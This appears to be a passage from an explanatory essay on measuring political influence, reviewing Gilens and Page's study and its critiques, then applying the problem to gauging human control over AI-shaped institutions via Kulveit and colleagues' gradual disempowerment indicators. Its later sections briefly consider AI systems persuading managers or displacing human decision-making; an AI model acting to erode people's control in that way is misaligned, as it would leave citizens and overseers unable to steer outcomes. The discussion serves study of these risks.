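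A bank would need about 1,500 test decisions, half with each recommendation, to estimate the recommendation's effect to within five percentage points. This is feasible because a bank makes many similar decisions. A national government makes far fewer, and nobody can randomly assign what the public wants.

### Who influences American policy

The best-known attempt to measure citizens' influence over a government is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of the population does. They also recorded the positions of interest groups and whether the government made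 the change within four years.

Their main result came from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how the chance of a policy change rises with one group's support when the other groups' positions stay the same. Bashir (2015) reprints these figures:

| Group | Considered alone | With the other groups held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
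| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and several news organisations reported that the United States was an oligarchy. They argued that average citizens often get what they want only because the affluent want it too, so their success would be due to luck rather than power.

The two groups usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell their influence apart. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors in the surveys. If the correlation were 1, no amount of data could show which group the government was responding to. At lower correlations, data can separate the two groups' influence, but the estimates are less certain than if the preferences were unrelated. In a regression with two explanatory variables that have a correlation of r, the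 uncertainty of each estimate is multiplied by 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.6 for a correlation of 0.78 and 2.9 for 0.94.

Bashir tested how much this mattered by generating artificial data with the same correlation of 0.78. He set the true figure for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half the affluent figure of 0.76, and ran a similar regression. In more than 20% of trials, the estimate for average citizens was 0.05 or less, which Gilens and Page counted as essentially zero. The problem disappeared when he lowered the correlation. A true figure of 0.03 would still be about two and a half times as likely as 0.41 to produce the published result. The published result is therefore compatible with average citizens having substantial influence, but the simulation isn't evidence that they do.

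Bashir also looked at the 185 questions on which the two income groups took opposite sides. Average citizens got their way on 47% of them. This contradicts the popular summary that the rich almost always win, but it doesn't show that the groups have similar influence. The government made only about a third of the proposed changes, and when the groups disagreed, average citizens were more often the ones opposing the change. If they opposed the change in 60% of these cases and the government ignored both groups, they would still get their way 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 53% of the time.

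Peter Enns made a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). He argued that even when the affluent and the middle class differ in how much they support a policy, the results are about what one would expect if the government listened only to the middle class. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns noted that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If the middle class had been as successful as the affluent on those policies, only about 20 outcomes would have been different, or 1.1% of the total.

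That figure describes how much unequal influence changed policy while the groups mostly agreed. A measure of power should cover what would happen if they disagreed more often, and this figure doesn't cover that.

### How equal influence can look unequal

Gilens had earlier tried to avoid the overlap in preferences by studying only policies on which support differed between income groups by more than ten percentage points. There were 723 such policies for people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles. Support among the affluent predicted whether these policies passed (0.46), but support among the poor did not (0.02).

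Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when someone combines them. An invented example with 200 policies shows how this can happen:

| Policies | Low support among the poor | High support among the poor |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent like them more than the poor do | 32 of 80 pass (40%) | 10 of 20 pass (50%) |
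| The affluent like them less than the poor do | 4 of 20 pass (20%) | 24 of 80 pass (30%) |
| All policies | 36 of 100 pass (36%) | 34 of 100 pass (34%) |

In each of the first two rows, more support among the poor raises the chance of success by ten points. In the last row it seems to make almost no difference, because most of the policies with low support among the poor are ones the affluent like, which pass more often.

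When Enns separated the two kinds of policy in Gilens's data, the figure for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the figure for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He also created 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups had equal influence. For these datasets, Gilens's method typically gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as its results for the real data. This is strong evidence that the method can show inequality where none exists.

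It doesn't prove that influence is equal. In the invented example, policies that the affluent like more pass 20 points more often than others with the same support among the poor. This gap could result from the affluent having more influence. Enns examined the corresponding gap in the real data and found the evidence inconclusive. He thinks these data can't settle which income group has more influence, though he finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups. He also lists many other studies finding that policy responds similarly to different income groups, including one by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017).

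All these studies measure whether policies with more support are more likely to pass. A government that persuaded the public to support its existing plans would therefore look responsive. The surveys also can't show who kept a proposal from being discussed. Results for the affluent group are weak evidence about the very rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

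The same statistical problem would arise in measuring people's influence relative to AI systems. Developers train assistants to do what people approve of, so an assistant will often recommend what its users want. If an AI system advised a government and usually recommended what voters wanted, decades of records might not show whether officials were following the voters or the system. This would matter most if the system's recommendations and voters' wishes later diverged.

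### Indicators for whole societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work and ideas. Pay for labour has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, companies would depend less on employees, and governments could tax AI profits instead of wages, which would give them less reason to consider what citizens want. Losses of influence in one area could spread to others, because companies can spend money on lobbying and governments can shape culture.

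The argument depends on how much of people's political influence comes from their usefulness. Retired people keep a lot of influence without working, which suggests that votes and laws can protect it. But they live in countries that still need other people to work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if governments needed hardly anyone to work. Kulveit and colleagues think it is hard to recognise how much this dependence matters because every society has had it.

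People's control over outcomes is hard to measure. Workers have influence partly because they could strike, and a year without strikes may mean that they are content or that a strike would no longer matter. Most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose are proxies, which count something that often accompanies control. Only two directly measure influence on outcomes.

| Indicator | What it measures | What it leaves open |
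|---|---|---|
| Shares of GDP going to labour and to AI | Proxy: income | Whether people could redirect the economy |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Proxy: holdings | Who controls the AI-heavy companies |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Proxy: activity | Whether the owners could change those decisions |
| Amount of unsupervised spending by AI systems | Proxy: activity | Whether the spending follows people's instructions |
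| Share of popular content made by AI | Proxy: activity | Whether the content changes what people think |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Proxy: activity | Whether the relationships affect people's choices |
| Complexity of laws | Proxy: how well people can understand them | Whether voters could still change them |
| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security | Proxy: activity | Whether officials could overrule it |
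| Ability of AI systems to persuade people | Outcomes: AI's influence | How often AI systems use this ability |
| Effectiveness of democratic processes in changing outcomes | Outcomes: people's influence | How to separate voters' influence from that of others |

The last indicator is the closest to what an outcome-based measure requires, and the dispute over Gilens and Page's study shows how difficult it is to estimate. The proxies are easier to collect annually, but they can understate or overstate people's control. AI systems could make 90% of a company's major decisions while carrying out its owners' wishes exactly, or make none of them while persuading the managers who do.

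Researchers could check some of the proxies against experiments. For example, they could ask several companies to change, for a month, one of the goals they give their AI systems, and measure how much the companies' decisions change. If decisions changed less in companies that delegate more, the share of delegated decisions would be a reasonable warning sign. The same comparison might help answer one of Kulveit and colleagues' open questions, whether human influence becomes critically weak beyond certain thresholds.

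### What an estimate for humanity would need

Averaging such indicators would not give a figure for all of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, but notes that neither quantity has an agreed scale. Without agreed scales, subtracting one from the other gives no meaningful number.

An estimate would first need a causal model of how people's wishes affect events and what else affects them. Researchers could use the model to combine the results of smaller studies. Suppose majority support raises the chance of a new law on AI by 0.4, and the law raises the chance that companies change their systems by 0.5. If public opinion affects the companies only through the law, majority support raises the chance of a change by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If companies also respond directly to their customers, this figure leaves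 out part of the public's influence. The model would also have to predict when old results stop applying. An estimate of 0.4 from a period when human officials wrote the laws might be far too high once AI systems draft them.

People would also have to agree on a list of outcomes and how much each one counts. Gilens and Page built their list from whatever questions pollsters happened to ask. Bashir found that it included at least nine questions about NAFTA, a single trade agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy. This is an example of the red bus and blue bus problem. A list for humanity would need rules for grouping related outcomes and for weighing a trade agreement against a war.

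Finally, an estimate needs a time horizon. Gilens and Page allowed four years, so they counted a policy adopted in the fifth year as a failure. For the long-run future, it matters more whether people who lose control could get it back decades later. Existing records can't show this, so the estimate would depend mainly on the causal model. Researchers could calculate it under several models and report how widely the estimates differ.
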